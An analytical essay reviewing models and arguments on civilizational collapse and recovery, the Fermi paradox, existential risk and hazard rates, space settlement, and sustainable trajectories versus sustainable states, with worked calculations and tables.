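Each simulated civilization starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random shock hits, and the chance of a shock is the same each year. A collapse destroys some of its technology and reduces its resources to zero. The civilization then lies dormant for some decades, after which it regains a fixed fraction of its original stock and starts again. Blanco and colleagues count it as active whenever it has any resources left, and call the fraction of time it is active its duty cycle. The duty cycle ranges from about 0.38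 to 1.00 across the ten futures.

Much of this result follows from the inputs by simple division. In the future called Living with the Land, people start with 600 units and use 2.5 a year, so the stock lasts 240 years. After 100 dormant years they get back 10% of the original stock, which lasts 24 years, and this cycle then repeats. They are active for 384 of the 1,000 years, a duty cycle of 38%. For six of the futures, the table compares the simulated duty cycle with one calculated by hand in this way, without random shocks.

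| Future | Starting stock | Used per year | Dormant years | Stock restored | Duty cycle, simulated | Duty cycle, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 20 | 80% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 60 | 20% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
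| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 100 | 10% | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Blanco and colleagues chose these inputs to suit the story of each future, and they say that the values for collapse and recovery do not come from observation. The two futures with a perfect score, Golden Age and Out of Eden, use up no resources and face no shocks, so they cannot collapse. Oddly, Living with the Land has the highest rate of depletion of all ten, although it is supposed to be a low-impact society that respects ecological limits. Its low score results from that rate and is little evidence about simple living.

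In the seven futures that always collapse, the depletion rate and the fraction of resources restored after a collapse usually matter most. Blanco and colleagues found this by moving one input at a time between a low and a high value. The result follows almost directly from the model's rules, because after the first collapse these two inputs set the length of each active period, which is the restored stock divided by yearly use unless a shock cuts it short. Shocks mattered most only in the future called Sword of Damocles, where one strikes every 200 years on average and the original stock would have lasted 1,600 years.

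The amount of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect, because nothing else in the model depends on technology. A society that keeps 20% of it recovers as quickly as one that keeps 90%. This weakens the case for seed vaults and stores of essential knowledge, which Blanco and colleagues recommend as ways to raise the fraction restored after a collapse. Both may well be good ideas, but in the equations that fraction sets how much of a stock of resources is refilled. A library would more naturally preserve technology, which makes almost no difference in the model.

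The 1,000-year cut-off also affects the results. It creates some of the reported sharp thresholds, where a small change in depletion or recovery greatly increases the time a civilization is active. Ouroboros starts with 800 units, so if it used slightly less than 0.8 a year, its first collapse would fall just outside the simulation and its duty cycle would jump to 1.00. Over a longer period, the large initial stock matters less, and Living with the Land would settle into 24 active years out of every 124, or 19%. Even that is optimistic, because under the rules every collapse ends in recovery, and resources are restored each time however much earlier generations have used.

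Blanco and colleagues also suggest that intermittent civilizations could help explain why astronomers have found no signs of aliens, but their own figures imply that the effect is small. If every civilization were active only 38% of the time, a search would still find more than a third as many as if all were always active. Intermittency could therefore explain why a search misses a few civilizations, but it is very unlikely to explain why a search finds none in a galaxy that has many.

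### The missing aliens

The puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens is known as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and by common estimates a civilization with starships could spread across it in 1 to 100 million years. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart concluded that humans are probably the only advanced civilization in it. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that he moved too fast. Their argument runs as follows:

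1. No civilization can go on increasing its use of Earth's resources exponentially.
2. Human populations that expand exponentially often exhaust what they live on. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have grown slowly and are no less intelligent.
3. Hart expected aliens to spread across the galaxy because humans had spread across Earth. If aliens resemble humans in this respect, they may well face similar limits.
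4. A fast-growing civilization must therefore slow down or collapse. One that slows down may not have reached us yet, and one that collapses may leave nothing that we have noticed.
5. The absence of visible aliens therefore shows at most that no fast-growing civilization has lasted. Slow-growing civilizations, and the remnants of collapsed ones, may still exist.

The arithmetic of growth strongly supports the opening premise, but the historical premise is weaker. Haqq-Misra and Baum single out Easter Island as a case where resource depletion helped cause a major population decline, but the 2024 genome study is strong evidence against that reading. They cite other collapses too, but Wright and colleagues observe that countless civilizations have collapsed on Earth without permanently stopping the growth of humanity's population or energy use. No known collapse has been global. The historical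 record is also a poor guide to how often growth ends in collapse, because a population that simply levelled off leaves less for archaeologists to explain.

Wright and colleagues mainly criticize the step from slow growth to slow expansion, asking why limits on growth within each settlement should prevent people from founding new ones. They consider a civilization whose technology never improves and which sends out one ship every 10,000 years. Each ship travels at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, about as fast as planets orbit the Sun, and can go no further than about 33 light-years. Stars drift past one another, so new ones come within range about every 100,000 years, and every colony can launch ships of its own. Wright and colleagues calculate that such a civilization would still fill the galaxy in at most a billion years, a tenth of the galaxy's age.

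This expansion does not require a growing population in any settlement. Sustainable living would even speed it up, because a colony that lasts longer can launch more ships. Expansion does not require overcrowding either. Wright and colleagues point out that Europeans founded their first colonies in America when they had the ships and various social and political reasons, not because Europe was full. The sustainability solution can explain the empty sky only if something stopped every civilization and all its colonies, throughout their history, from launching even this rarely. Haqq-Misra and Baum give no mechanism that would do so. If civilizations are very rare, it is easier to believe that all of them failed, but then Hart was nearly right.

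The rebuttal also rests on an uncertain premise. Expansion continues only if each colony founds, on average, more than one successful colony before it dies. If each colony launched a ship every 10,000 years and one ship in three succeeded, colonies would have to last more than 30,000 years on average, at least three times as long as civilization has existed on Earth. More frequent launches would shorten the time needed. Wright and colleagues show that such voyages are physically possible, but nobody knows whether a ship could keep its passengers or their embryos alive for tens of thousands of years, or how long a colony would last. The sustainability solution could still be right if civilizations nearly always fail before they reach this threshold, but that is a demanding condition because a single exception might be enough to settle the galaxy.

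Haqq-Misra and Baum also argue that the silence of the galaxy makes it more likely that humanity must change to sustainable development to avoid collapse. They add that the silence does not prove this, since the limits to growth may lie beyond a single planet, and an asteroid could destroy a sustainable civilization too. They are right that the silence raises the probability, but the size of the increase depends on how surprising the silence is. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that fast growth always ends in collapse, and puts the chance of a silent galaxy at 90% if it does and 60% if it does not. On seeing no aliens, they should raise their 50% to 60%. If they instead think life is so rare that the galaxy would probably be silent anyway, say with a chance of 89%, their estimate should rise only to 50.3%.

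## Collapses that cannot be undone

Salt ruined the fields around Ur and overfishing depleted the fishery off Newfoundland, but people elsewhere carried on. A worldwide collapse would leave no population unaffected. It would still be temporary if the survivors could rebuild, so anyone who calls a collapse irreversible has to explain what would prevent survivors from rebuilding.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures such losses against technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity might die out before reaching it, or survive without ever reaching it, which he calls permanent stagnation. It might also reach maturity and then waste it, for instance because bad values had become permanent. But if humanity realizes much of its potential and then dies out because the universe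 has no usable energy left, Bostrom counts that as a success.

### What makes a loss permanent

Extinction is the clearest case. Like Tonn, Bostrom does not count on another intelligent species evolving to replace humanity, especially if whatever killed humans also killed the great apes. Even if one did evolve, it might lack the qualities humans have reason to value.

However, Baum and colleagues cite a study of chains of disasters, which found that humanity is difficult to wipe out unless a single event is enough to do it. Estimates of the smallest human population that could survive for many generations run from 150 to 40,000, and groups of perhaps 70 people may have founded the populations of the Americas and Polynesia. Survivors must live close enough together to have children, so 500 people in one valley could have a better chance than 500 split among ten bunkers. A small group on a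 remote island might last for generations before a storm or a feud killed them.

A war that killed 99% of the world's eight billion people would leave 80 million, far more than any of these estimates require. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that going from such a war to one that killed everyone would be much worse than going from peace to the first war, because only total extinction would end a history that might run for another billion years. His judgement assumes that the 80 million would rebuild. If they never did, humanity would lose nearly as much of its future as if everyone had died.

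Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so he asks for an explanation of why recovery would fail. He is also sceptical of endless cycles of collapse and recovery. Something would have to destroy global civilization every time without killing everyone, and each new civilization would have to fail to learn from the last. If a civilization has a 10% chance of reaching technological maturity and a 5% chance of permanent collapse in each cycle, the chance that it is still cycling after 50 cycles is only about 0.03%. Two thirds of such histories end in maturity and one third in permanent collapse. The cycling is therefore unlikely to last forever, and its danger is the chance that it ends in permanent collapse.

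Stagnation could also be a plateau, in which technology stops advancing well short of maturity. Bostrom's example is a stable world government that blocks further change. He expects plateaus, like cycles, to end eventually, though that depends on how well such a government could preserve itself.

### Could industry start a second time?

The most concrete reason recovery might fail is a lack of resources. People have already burned the cheapest and most accessible fossil fuels and mined the best ores, so survivors could not industrialize the way Britain did in the eighteenth century. Baum and colleagues divide recovery into two stages, agriculture and then industry, because a society needs surplus food before it can spare workers for factories.

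Baum and colleagues expect farming to return. Survivors would inherit crops and livestock that thousands of years of breeding have improved, and libraries would hold instructions, including guides written for this purpose, such as Lewis Dartnell's from 2014. But soils would be worn or salty in places, and the most accessible phosphate would be largely gone. If survivors lost farming for a long time, the climate could delay its return. People have had much the same mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years. That period included three warm intervals between ice ages, but people developed agriculture only in the latest and most stable one. Baum and colleagues take this as a rough sign that one warm interval in three is suitable for farming, but they say three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

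They are much less hopeful about industry. In their sketch, which has no numbers, a society that has lost industry has about an even chance of regaining it. One reason is that industry arose only once, in Britain, although China, Greece, India and Rome all had advanced learning and large trading networks. The economic historian Robert Allen credits Britain's expensive labour and cheap energy and capital, while Joel Mokyr credits Enlightenment science and British institutions. If many conditions had to coincide, they might not do so again.

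But we can infer little from a single case about how likely the event was. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that industry may have spread too fast for anyone else to develop it independently. Survivors would also have an advantage over eighteenth-century Britain, since they could see from the ruins around them that industry was possible and learn some of how it worked.

The shortage of ores looks fairly easy to overcome, because using a metal does not destroy it. Much of the metal now lies in cities and landfills, already refined. If a catastrophe killed 99% of people and left the buildings standing, each survivor would have a hundred times as much metal as each person has now. Baum and colleagues caution that medieval European forges were not hot enough to melt iron, but a smith can shape hot iron without melting it. If the steel rusted away over the centuries, the rust would be a kind of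 iron ore.

Fuel is the harder problem, because burning coal leaves nothing to salvage. Rivers and wind are relatively easy to tap, and hydropower yields a lot of energy for the energy invested, at least with modern equipment. Smelting also needs carbon, which charcoal can supply, but Saxony's shortage of wood suggests that an industry running on wood and water would start small. Whether it could grow is much less clear. To replace coal with solar panels, for example, it would probably have to make highly purified silicon. Baum and colleagues expect successor civilizations to be smaller than ours, mainly for lack of fossil fuels, but they say nobody can yet be confident of this.

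Survivors might have a very long time to recover, so even a slow recovery could succeed. If they had only a 1% chance of restarting industry in any century, they would have a 95% chance of doing so within 30,000 years. Permanent failure would be as likely as success over that period if the chance per century were about 0.23%. Baum and colleagues cite climate models that extend the present warm period by at least 30,000 years, so the window for industry before the ice returns looks much longer than the few thousand years they suggest it might last.

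The chance per century of industry returning could also fall over time as books rotted and scientific habits faded, and survivors might reject industry if they blamed it for the catastrophe. Baum and colleagues therefore think that if industry returns, it will most likely do so soon after a collapse. Depleted resources would probably make recovery slower and smaller, but depletion alone is weak evidence that industry would never return.

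### Dangers people have made

Humanity has survived natural disasters for 300,000 years. If they had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each century, the chance of surviving that long would have been only 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. This inference is slightly weaker than it looks, since nobody would be around to make it if humanity had died out. Bostrom notes that studies of individual hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes also give very small probabilities of extinction in the next century or so.

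He thinks most of the risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity, particularly advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Baum and colleagues add nuclear war, global warming and accidents in physics experiments. Soot from a nuclear war could darken and cool the planet for years, starving people in countries that no bomb had hit. People could design pathogens deadlier than any that evolved naturally. Some present actions would do harm only after another disaster. Burning the remaining accessible coal, for example, would make it harder for survivors to rebuild. Baum and colleagues are unsure whether greenhouse gas emissions would help or hinder a return to farming.

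Estimates of the total risk are high but very uncertain. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that civilization would collapse by 2100 at 50%. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six. In 2013 Bostrom described estimates of 10% to 20% for this century as fairly typical.

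These figures agree less than they seem to, because a collapse, an extinction and an existential catastrophe are different events. People could recover from the collapse Rees had in mind. All the figures also depend heavily on personal judgement, as Bostrom says of his own range, and people who already worry about catastrophe may be more likely to study it. Even the newest figure is several years old, and AI and biotechnology have changed a great deal since 2020.

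Very low estimates have a different weakness, which Bostrom explains using work by Ord and two colleagues. Suppose a careful study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the study contains a serious mistake, in which case the true chance is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake.

### The odds of lasting

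A civilization that hopes to last for trillions of years has to survive every century in turn. Call its chance of destruction in any one century, given that it has survived so far, the hazard rate *h*. If *h* never changes, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *h*)^*n*. Setting this equal to one half shows that, for small *h*, an even chance requires

*h* ≈ ln 2 / *n* ≈ 0.69 / *n*

A trillion years is ten billion centuries, so a 50% chance of lasting that long requires a risk of irreversible collapse of about 7 in 100 billion per century. If the risk is 10% per century, the chance of survival falls to 50% after about 660 years.

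A civilization has no chance of surviving for ever if its risk of irreversible collapse per century stays constant above zero. It has some chance if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each century, the risks add up to 10% + 5% + 2.5% + ..., which never exceeds 20%, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 81%. In general, a civilization has some chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard rates, added over all future centuries, have a finite sum. The table compares several patterns.

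| Risk per century | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 trillion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every century | 35% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 7 in 100 billion in every century | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 10%, then 10%/2, 10%/3, 10%/4 and so on | 74% | 37% | 9% | 0 |
| 10%, halving each century | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Under the third pattern, risk falls too slowly for a civilization to survive forever, but the civilization still has a 9% chance of reaching a trillion years. To last an extremely long time, a civilization would have to keep reducing its risk, though not necessarily by half every century. If the risk did halve every century, the rate would drop below 7 in 100 billion after about 3,000 years, and half of all the danger the civilization would ever face would come in the first century.

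### Why high risk can make survival worth less

If so much of the danger comes early, reducing it now might seem enormously valuable. Bostrom calculates that if Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, and each lived for a century, 10¹⁶ lives would still be to come. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth, on average, a hundred million lives.

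The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, objects that people who rate the present danger very high are not entitled to this figure. Avoiding extinction now secures the next billion years only if nothing else goes wrong in that time. He starts from a simple model, which he takes from Ord, in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving it and all the centuries before it:

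*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk of irreversible collapse stays at 20% per century, the expected value of the future is equal to that of only four centuries like this one, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk stays at 0.1%.

If people cut this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged, they raise the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. If humanity survives, this century and those that follow are together worth *v*/*r* on average, where *v* is the value of one century. The expected benefit is the product of the two, *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. For example, halving a risk of 20% adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, and halving a risk of 2% adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth fifty, so each is worth half a century. But cutting the risk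 by one percentage point is worth ten times more when the risk is 2% than when it is 20%.

Thorstad then tries assumptions that should raise the value of reducing risk. He first lets the value of each century grow with the square of time, since future centuries might be better or more populous than this one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about five million present centuries if the risk is 0.02%, but only 4.5 if it is 20%. He also considers cutting the risk in every century at once. With a 20% risk and constant value per century, a 10% cut in all of them would add five ninths of a century's value, and a 90% cut would add only 45 centuries.

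He thinks the best way out for people who believe the present risk is high is the hypothesis that humanity is in a "time of perils", a phrase he quotes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, technology has given people the means to destroy themselves before they have learned to manage it, and the danger will drop sharply if they survive the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for three centuries and one in a million per century afterwards. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 12,800 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. The value depends on how far the risk falls and how soon. If the risk falls only to 1%, the same cut is worth 1.3 centuries, and if it falls to one in a million only after fifty centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century.

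Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. Bostrom gives reasons to expect risk to fall once humanity reaches technological maturity. There would be fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, superintelligent advisers could foresee threats, and a disaster on one planet could not kill the people on others. These reasons support some fall in risk, but they do not show that it would be as steep as the hypothesis requires. A civilization might also never reach maturity, or take so long to reach it that the early dangers destroy it first.

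Someone who gives the three-century version of the hypothesis only a 1% chance of being true, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, should still value the 10% cut at about 128 centuries. Thorstad cannot easily dismiss this figure, because he accepts ordinary expected-value reasoning for the sake of his argument, though he mentions a wider worry about letting small chances of enormous gains dominate decisions. He is clearly right that high present risk does not by itself make reducing it more valuable. His argument also matters for anyone who hopes for a civilization that lasts a trillion years. They are already assuming that risk can fall very steeply, because at anything like present estimates the chance of lasting that long is effectively zero.

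### Safety in numbers

Eubanks (2008) distinguishes two ways to last, through numbers and through intelligence. Natural selection relies on numbers, since a species can lose most of its members and continue. A single civilization has to rely on intelligence, because one mistake could end it. Settling other worlds would give a civilization numbers as well.

*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) calculates how many copies something needs if each independently faces the same risk. The number grows only with the logarithm of time. Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance of destruction per century, and survivors always resettle the lost ones before the next century begins. The chance of losing all *n* settlements in the same century is then 0.1^*n*, so each extra settlement cuts that chance to a tenth. A civilization with eleven settlements would have about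 a 90% chance of lasting a trillion years. One that started with a single settlement and added two each time it became ten times older would have at least an 84% chance of lasting for ever, and would need only 21 settlements after a trillion years.

These odds depend on resettlement as well as independence. Suppose a million settlements each face a 1% risk per century but are too far apart to help one another. There would be an even chance that at least one survived for about 140,000 years, compared with 6,900 years for a single settlement. Survivors need enough contact to replace lost settlements, but contact can also spread danger between them.

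In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) replies to Thorstad that settling space could end the dangerous period. He does not conclude that people should do it. He cites Daniel Deudney and Phil Torres, who argue that expansion into space could create dangers worse than those on Earth, and adds that the overall result could be bad if most settlements became dystopias.

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, warns of new dangers that could spread to every settlement, however many there were. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of empty space, which would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Others include self-replicating machines built to destroy civilizations, and strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact.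 Stone accepts that spreading out protects people from asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war, though he points out that almost none of these would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. Settling several star systems would also protect against a flare or supernova.

Stone argues that if any settlement could trigger such a disaster, then more settlements mean more chances for one of them to do so, by accident or on purpose. He thinks even a tiny chance per settlement would become a near certainty over enough time. In a comment on the essay, Ord offered a simple model of the trade-off. Suppose each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. With *n* planets, the risk that the whole civilization ends in a given century is roughly

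0.1^*n* + *n*/1,000,000

The risk per century is 10% with one planet, about 1% with two, and lowest with six, at about seven in a million. Each further planet adds more shared danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is about 63%. Ord chose the numbers only to illustrate the pattern, but they show how hard it would be to last a trillion years. Even with six planets, the civilization would have a 50% chance of lasting only about ten million years. For the same chance of lasting a trillion years, each planet's risk of destroying everyone could be no more than about six in a trillion per century.

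The weakest step in Stone's argument is the one from a tiny chance to near certainty. It holds if the chance stays above some fixed level, but not if the chance keeps falling fast enough. Ord points out that the actual probability must become extremely low, but people's confidence that it is low need not be nearly as extreme, so a civilization could be safe enough without being able to prove it. He also suggests ways to settle worlds without giving each one the power to destroy the rest. Some could have machines but no people, while others could be low-technology societies or virtual worlds whose inhabitants could not control anything outside.

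Other readers doubted the dangers themselves. Lukas Finnveden thinks that an advanced civilization could probably detect hostile machines and destroy them before they became too powerful. Attackers many light-years away would have to concentrate a great deal of energy on a small target, and defenders could make their property harder to hit by moving it unpredictably. He takes vacuum decay more seriously but questions Stone's 50% chance that it is possible. That figure comes from a survey question about whether vacuum decay could happen at all, and respondents gave a significantly lower chance that anyone could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything that physics permits. Finnveden answered that physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms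 of matter.

Stone acknowledges that the probabilities he assigns to each danger are guesses, and he explained in the comments that "probably" in his title meant only a little over 50%. He also thinks his list contains less than half of the dangers that could destroy a galactic civilization, which is hard to test but reasonable given how little anyone knows about the limits of technology. His case is strongest against the assumption that more settlements always mean more safety, and much weaker as a prediction that expansion will end in disaster.

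Jelle Donders, another reader, noted that in 100 to 150 billion years the expansion of the universe would cut off the Milky Way and its neighbouring galaxies from everything else. After that, vacuum decay in a distant galaxy could not reach them. Settlements in different groups of galaxies would therefore be independent for most of a trillion years, but they could no longer resettle one another's worlds.

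Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people know how to govern what follows, because a single mission could start an expansion that nobody controls. Several readers thought enforcement would be easier than he fears, for instance if AI monitors travelled with the settlers. Stone doubts that the earliest launch would be irreversible, since it would probably be slow and faster ships could catch up with it later. As Stone recalls Deudney's argument, the point of no return is much nearer, at a self-sustaining colony on Mars, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and nobody on Earth could control it.

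## Why short-term and long-term sustainability can conflict

Stone would keep people in the solar system until they know how to govern what happens outside it. But while they wait, people would go on using up fuels and ores and facing the dangers they already face. A policy that made present society last longer could therefore reduce humanity's chance of lasting for a very long time. Bostrom thinks this conflict is real and proposes a different notion of sustainability to deal with it.

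### The rocket

Bostrom distinguishes a sustainable state, in which a civilization could remain for a long time, from a sustainable trajectory, a path of development with a high chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. A trajectory can be sustainable even if civilization could not stay for long at any stage along it.

He illustrates this with a rocket. It can stand on the launch pad for a long time before weather destroys it, and it can coast through space for a very long time. It can't stay in mid-air for long, because its engines are burning fuel that will soon run out. The crew could make the fuel last longer by throttling back until the rocket only just hovers, but it would crash when the tank was empty. They would do better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity.

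A real rocket wastes all the fuel it uses to hover. Each second of hovering uses fuel that could have added about 9.8 metres per second to the rocket's speed in space. A rocket that is 90% fuel by weight, with exhaust leaving at 3 kilometres per second, could hover for just under twelve minutes before running out of fuel.

Applied to humanity, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The present human condition is transitional, and people cannot remain in it for long.
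2. Reaching a condition that is both lasting and good takes resources that exist only in limited amounts.
3. Using those resources more slowly may prolong the dangerous stage, or leave too little to get out of it.
4. The safest path may therefore use some finite resources faster than a policy of prolonging the present would.

Bostrom's lasting and good condition is technological maturity, but he does not claim to know what people should do once they reach it. He argues that present ideas about value may be badly confused. If so, the best aim is a future humanity with sounder judgement, better cooperation and much greater powers, whose values have not been corrupted on the way. Those people could work out what is worth doing and then do it. Economists call the benefit of keeping choices open in this way option value.

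### How far humanity resembles a rocket

There is good evidence that the present condition cannot last, since its main fuels are finite and most estimates of the risk of catastrophe are high. But it does not follow that society must either advance further or collapse. Unlike a rocket, which needs fuel to hover, a society might level off and live on sunlight. Even if this plateau eventually ended, 10,000 years of it would give people a long time to plan.

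A civilization also needs finite resources less urgently than a rocket does. New energy systems take fuel and metal to build, and so would settlements in space, but judgement, cooperation and sound values require very little of either. A civilization that lacked these qualities could fail even with plenty of fuel.

The comparison also assumes that people could stay in space. A rocket can coast there indefinitely, but its crew need air and food. In Resilience's *In conversation* (2026), an exchange with the energy scholar Dave Murphy, the physicist Tom Murphy points out that nobody can yet run a sealed artificial ecosystem that supports human life even for months. Rockets still have to take oxygen to the space station. This is a fair reason not to leave early, but it is weak evidence about what people could build in ten thousand years.

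The comparison with a rocket is most misleading about speed. More thrust gets a rocket out of danger sooner, but faster technological progress may create dangers that people are not ready for. Bostrom gives the example of a discovery that would let many individuals cause immense destruction, with no defence against it. Civilization could not survive such a discovery, because in a large enough population someone would use it. Nuclear weapons might have been like this if they had not required a rare and expensive material.

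A simple formula with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the transition takes *n* centuries, that dangers already present add a risk *h* in each of them, and that haste adds a further risk *k*/*n*, which shrinks as people take more time. The total risk is then roughly

*hn* + *k*/*n*

If *h* is 1% and *k* is 16%, the risk is 17% for a transition of one century, 8% for four centuries and 17% again for sixteen. The risk is lowest when the length in centuries is the square root of *k*/*h*, which here is four. If *h* were 4%, the best length would be two centuries. Nobody knows either number, and haste may not affect the risk in the way the formula assumes.

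Engineers can calculate the best rate at which to burn a rocket's fuel, but Bostrom acknowledges that the problem of minimizing existential risk "has no known solution". He adds that the shortest path to maturity may not be the best one, and elsewhere he calls a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the time available. His argument therefore shows that a safe path might use resources faster, but it gives no reason to think that any particular increase is safe. Someone who wants to burn more coal still has to show that doing so would help people reach a better condition.

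Bostrom's target is also open to question. His rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole is to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects that many actions could greatly affect the long-term future in other ways, so following this rule alone can lead to poor or even harmful decisions. Two trajectories might each have a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe but lead to futures of very different value. They would be equally sustainable in Bostrom's sense, but people would have good reason to prefer the one with the better future.

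### What an investor can measure

The difference between a state and a trajectory matters to anyone who decides which projects count as sustainable. Governments increasingly publish lists of approved investments, such as the European Union's Taxonomy for Sustainable Activities. In *Operationalising sustainability*, Friederich and Symons (2022) present a dilemma for such decisions. They think no definition of sustainability can both give assessors a repeatable procedure and pick out practices that reliably improve the welfare of future generations.

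Some definitions of sustainability track a form of capital. Assessors can measure how much forest a country has, or estimate the total value of its natural and made capital, but Friederich and Symons see no reason to assume that preserving any particular quantity will maximize the expected welfare of future people. Under "dynamic" definitions, which are close to Bostrom's proposal, an activity is sustainable if it can be expected to lead to a future with high welfare. This is the right goal, but to apply such a definition, assessors would have to predict how whole societies will develop and agree on which outcomes are better. Honest assessors could easily disagree, and they could not resolve the disagreement by measuring anything.

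The everyday definition, that a practice is sustainable if people can continue it indefinitely, has the same problem. When a forest's climate is changing, for example, people must first decide whether the practice is growing one kind of tree or growing timber. To decide, they need both a forecast and a view about what matters.

The expansion of mining to build renewable energy is one of the clearest cases. No mine can be worked forever, so the expansion fails the everyday test of sustainability, but Friederich and Symons think it improves humanity's prospects. A strict rule against depletion would save the ore but leave people burning coal. A rule that approved mines for their expected benefits would rely on forecasts that new turbines will replace coal-fired power stations rather than just add to the supply, and every mining company would have a reason to make such forecasts.

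Friederich and Symons conclude that what counts as sustainable will remain politically disputed. They suggest that governments use a few narrower measures, such as life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions, which cover everything from making a product to disposing of it.

Their dilemma is a strong objection to any official label that claims to cover all of sustainability, but a weaker one to measuring natural capital, because a measure can be useful without maximizing anything. Scientists can measure the ozone layer, for example, and preserving it would help people in almost any future on Earth. Life-cycle emissions are an equally incomplete measure, since a project with low emissions could still waste phosphorus or destroy a habitat. A few such measures could warn people of particular dangers, but even perfect scores would not show that a civilization was on a safe path.

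### Burning fossil fuel to replace it

Suppose a society gets all its energy from fossil fuel, and building enough solar equipment to replace that fuel would take as much energy as the society uses in five years. Suppose also that ordinary fuel use falls steadily to zero as the equipment comes into service. The table compares three plans, measuring fuel in years of present use and ignoring repairs.

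| Plan | Fuel burned in the first year | Fuel burned before its use ends |
|---|---|---|
| Build over 25 years | 1.2 | 17.5 |
| Build over 50 years | 1.1 | 30 |
| Build nothing | 1.0 | the whole stock |

After 30 years, the society that builds nothing has burned as much fuel as the 50-year plan ever will and still depends on fuel for everything, even though it looked the most careful in the first year. The fastest plan uses the least fuel in total, despite using the most at first, and leaves the most coal for anyone who has to rebuild after a collapse. None of the three societies is in a sustainable state while it burns fuel, but the one that builds fastest has the best claim to be on a sustainable trajectory.

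That claim depends on fuel use falling. If the society added solar power but kept burning as much fuel as before, 25 years of building would use 30 years' worth of fuel and replace none of it. In the first part of the exchange at Resilience, Dave Murphy concedes that renewable energy has so far largely added to other energy use, but he thinks it would be a mistake to assume that this will continue. He also cites research, without naming a study, that finds electrification alone would cut the energy delivered to users worldwide by 40%, because electric machines waste less.

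Tom Murphy is much less hopeful. In the conversation, held in 2023 and 2024 (Murphy, 2026, *Two Murphys, Part 3*), he separates the future of humanity from the future of "modernity", his word for the present industrial way of life. He thinks humanity could last a long time but modernity cannot. In the third part, published at Resilience, he argues that if anything critical to modernity can run out, it does not help that something else, such as sunlight, will not. The equipment that collects sunlight and wind wears out, and people would have to keep mining forever to replace it. He expects recycling to delay this by a few centuries at most.

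Dave Murphy rightly answers that a resource critical today may not be critical in thirty years, because economies adapt. Whale oil seemed critical to modern life in 1850, and hardly anyone uses it now. But people replaced it mainly with petroleum products, which also come from a finite stock. A long record of moving from one stock to the next is not strong evidence that people can move from stocks to flows. It is also little reason for optimism about phosphorus, which has no substitute in farming.

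Tom Murphy's estimate that recycling could keep a metal in use for a few centuries is less certain than he makes it sound. The estimate fits a metal that spends fifty years in each product if people recover 90% of it each time, but at 99% the metal would last ten times as long. His conclusion therefore depends on how good recycling can become, and physics does not limit recovery to 90%.

He also raises a problem that better recycling would not solve. Modern societies have used abundant energy to clear forests and break up habitats, and clean energy could power the same machines. In the first part at Resilience, he says that the world now has 2.5 kilograms of wild land mammal per person, down from 80 kilograms in 1800. Much of that fall reflects the roughly eightfold growth of the human population, but his figures still imply that the animals' total weight has fallen by about three quarters.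 Dave Murphy replies that energy makes such damage possible but does not cause it, just as doughnuts do not make people gain weight unless they choose to eat them. That may be true, but cheap energy makes the destructive choice easier, so a society that builds solar power quickly still needs another way to protect its remaining habitats and wildlife.

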